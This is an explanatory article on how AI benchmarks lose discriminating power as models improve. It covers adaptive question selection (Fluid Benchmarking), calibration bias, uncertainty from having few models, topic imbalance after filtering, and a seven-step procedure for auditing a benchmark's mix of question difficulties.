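### How medium questions become easy

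Questions get easier for the best models as those models improve. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis of 11 benchmarks, GPQA Diamond had the highest average information and the most room for the best model to improve. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark was released. The best score is now 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it.

If every question has the same curve, with a = 1 and a 25% chance of guessing correctly, each question provides 0.055 units of information about a model that scores 39%, 0.155 about one that scores 68%, and 0.046 about one that scores 95%. Under these assumptions, the benchmark provided about as little information about GPT-4 as it does about today's best models, and was most useful for models in between. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the information rises and falls more gradually as scores increase.

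A score of 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point gap between leading models could easily be luck. Running each model several times would reduce the noise from its varying answers but would not make the questions harder.

A builder can delay this decline by including questions that are too hard for current models. These questions make the benchmark less precise now, because they take up places that medium ones could fill. CARTE's medium tier was already easy for the three stronger models in the paper that introduced it, so its decline had already begun.

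### Choosing questions for each model

A builder can also avoid a fixed mix altogether. Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from computerised exams, in which each answer affects which question comes next. Their version, Fluid Benchmarking, works as follows:

1. Collect earlier models' results on a benchmark and fit a two-parameter curve to every question.
2. Give the new model a provisional ability.
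3. Calculate how much information each unused question carries at that ability, and give the model the most informative one.
4. Estimate the model's ability again from all its answers so far, keeping the questions' curves fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has answered the planned number of questions, then report its estimated ability instead of its accuracy.

Suppose a benchmark has one question at every half unit of difficulty, all with a = 1, and the evaluator starts by assuming that abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model solves the question at difficulty 0, which raises its estimated ability to 0.40. The unused question nearest to that estimate is at 0.5. The model solves it too, and the estimate rises to 0.76. It then fails the question at 1.0, and the estimate falls to 0.50. A model that failed the first question would have received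 an easier one next.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. They evaluated each model on six benchmarks at 61 to 94 points during training. They measured validity as the error in using a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill. They measured instability by adding up the rises and falls in a model's score during training and dividing by the net change. Lower numbers are better for both.

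| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, earlier method | Rank error, Fluid | Instability, earlier method | Instability, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| 460 | 15.9 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

The earlier methods differ from row to row in the table, so the fair comparison is within each row. Fluid Benchmarking predicted ranks much better than the earlier methods with 10 or 50 questions, but hardly better with 143. Its scores were far steadier at every length. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to reporting ability instead of accuracy, and the steadier scores to choosing questions adaptively. On MMLU, the method beat random selection on both measures with a fiftieth as many questions.

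These results best support the use Hofmann and colleagues intended, tracking a model during training, when its ability changes enormously. They are weaker evidence that the method helps rank finished frontier models. The method also can't find a suitable question if the benchmark has none hard enough, so it would do little to restore GPQA Diamond's power to separate models. Because each model answers different questions, readers can't compare raw accuracy and have to rely on the fitted curves.

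### Calibrating on the models being ranked

Both fixed and adaptive selection depend on earlier results, and the choice of models that produced those results can bias a ranking. CARTE used the results of 32 models to set its difficulty tiers, then ranked the same models by tier. Because of regression to the mean, a new model of equal ability would probably do better on the hard questions than those 32 did.

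Selecting questions for high discrimination can make noise look like a difference in ability. Suppose a builder tests 1,000 questions that are unrelated to ability on twelve models whose abilities are already known, and keeps the questions whose scores correlate with ability at 0.30 or higher. About 170 will pass, with an average correlation of 0.45. On a new group of models, the expected correlation for those questions is zero.

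The remedy is to calibrate on some models and test on others. Hofmann and colleagues left out the six test models and their close relatives when they fitted their curves. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues collected results for 213 models, estimated each question's discrimination from 80% of them and tested on the other 20%. Using a small subset of each of five benchmarks, they predicted models' full scores with an average error of 2.3%. For MMLU-Pro, 2.5% of the questions were enough for an average error of 1.2%. But a random split can put one version of a model in the calibration set and another in the test set, which makes prediction look easier than it would be for an unfamiliar model.

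### Too few models

A solve rate based on few models is a rough estimate. If n models behave like independent draws from a larger population, a solve rate of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near one half, that is 14 percentage points with 12 models, 9 with 32 and 5 with 100. Under CARTE's cut-offs, a question with a true solve rate of 50% would count as hard 19% of the time with 12 models and 11% of the time with 32.

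Running the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that repeated runs reduce the noise in one model's answers but don't add another model to the sample. The precision of a question's estimated properties depends mainly on the number of distinct models.

Takayama and Shimizu suggest recording the probability each model assigns to the correct option, as well as whether it chose that option, to get more information from each model. In their simulations, adding models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates more than adding the same number of models with right-or-wrong scores. However, some companies don't release these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple equivalent. Adding noisy right-or-wrong results to a precise set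 of probabilities could also make the estimates worse when every observation had equal weight.

### What filtering removes

Dropping easy questions can unintentionally change a benchmark's balance of topics as well as its difficulty. Schroeder and colleagues' middle-school set has 88 questions on engineering design and 96 on astronomy (Earth's place in the universe), so the two topics have nearly equal weight. Judging from the published percentages, removing every trivial question would leave about 14 on engineering design and 46 on astronomy. Astronomy would then count for more than three times as much as engineering design in the total score.

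Selecting for information about the strongest models has a similar effect, since it would favor adding engineering questions and dropping mathematics ones. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis, engineering questions had 69% of their information at abilities above 0, compared with about 41% for mathematics. But the set has only 18 engineering questions with usable results, far too few to support a general conclusion about engineering.

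The builder can limit this damage by first fixing the number of questions for each topic, then choosing questions by difficulty within each topic. The builder can also use the full benchmark to report what models know and the filtered set only to rank them, because a score of 60% on the filtered set doesn't mean that a model knows 60% of the subject.

### When medium-heavy is the wrong aim

Some benchmarks need a different mix because they have a different purpose. To test whether models pass a fixed threshold, a builder needs questions matched to that threshold, as in Lord's scholarship example. A benchmark that tests reliability should include many questions that an acceptable model almost never misses. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that a model misreads fewer than 1% of prescriptions. The model would have to read 299 randomly chosen prescriptions without a mistake, because a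 model with a 1% error rate would do that just under 5% of the time. Replacing routine prescriptions with medium-difficulty ones would rank models better, but the test would no longer measure the error rate in practice.

The school-science benchmark is more useful for a decision of this kind than its low discrimination suggests. Schroeder and colleagues wanted to help schools choose models they could run on their own computers. It is useful for a school to know that Nemotron 3 Nano, a fairly small model, answered 97% of the questions correctly, and the school may not care whether another model would score 98%.

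A benchmark meant to track progress over several years needs a wide range of difficulty, including questions that no current model can solve. Builders should check the answers to those questions especially carefully, because an unsolved question with a wrong answer key will seem too hard for AI for as long as it stays in the set.

A mix made up mostly of medium-difficulty questions makes the most sense for a benchmark with a short life and a narrow purpose, such as comparing this year's models of similar size.

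### A procedure for auditing a mix

A builder who has a set of questions and some model results can audit the mix in seven steps:

1. Write down which models the benchmark should separate, or which threshold it should test, before looking at the results.
2. Run as many distinct models as possible from different developers, including several near the level that matters. Set aside some models, along with their close relatives, for step 7.
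3. For each question, publish how many models solved it. Report how many questions separate no pair, both for the whole group and for the models named in step 1.
4. Calculate each model's accuracy by tier. If the tiers come from human labels and accuracy does not fall from easy to hard, don't use them to set the mix.
5. Correlate each question with the score on the rest of the benchmark. Have specialists review the questions with negative correlations and those that nearly every model failed.
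6. Count the questions on each topic before and after any filtering, and restore topics that have shrunk.
7. Draw several sets of equal size from the same pool, such as a medium-heavy set, an evenly spread set and a random set. See which one best predicts how the models set aside in step 2 rank on questions outside all of the sets.

The builder should repeat steps 3 and 7 when stronger models appear, and put a date and a list of models beside every difficulty label.
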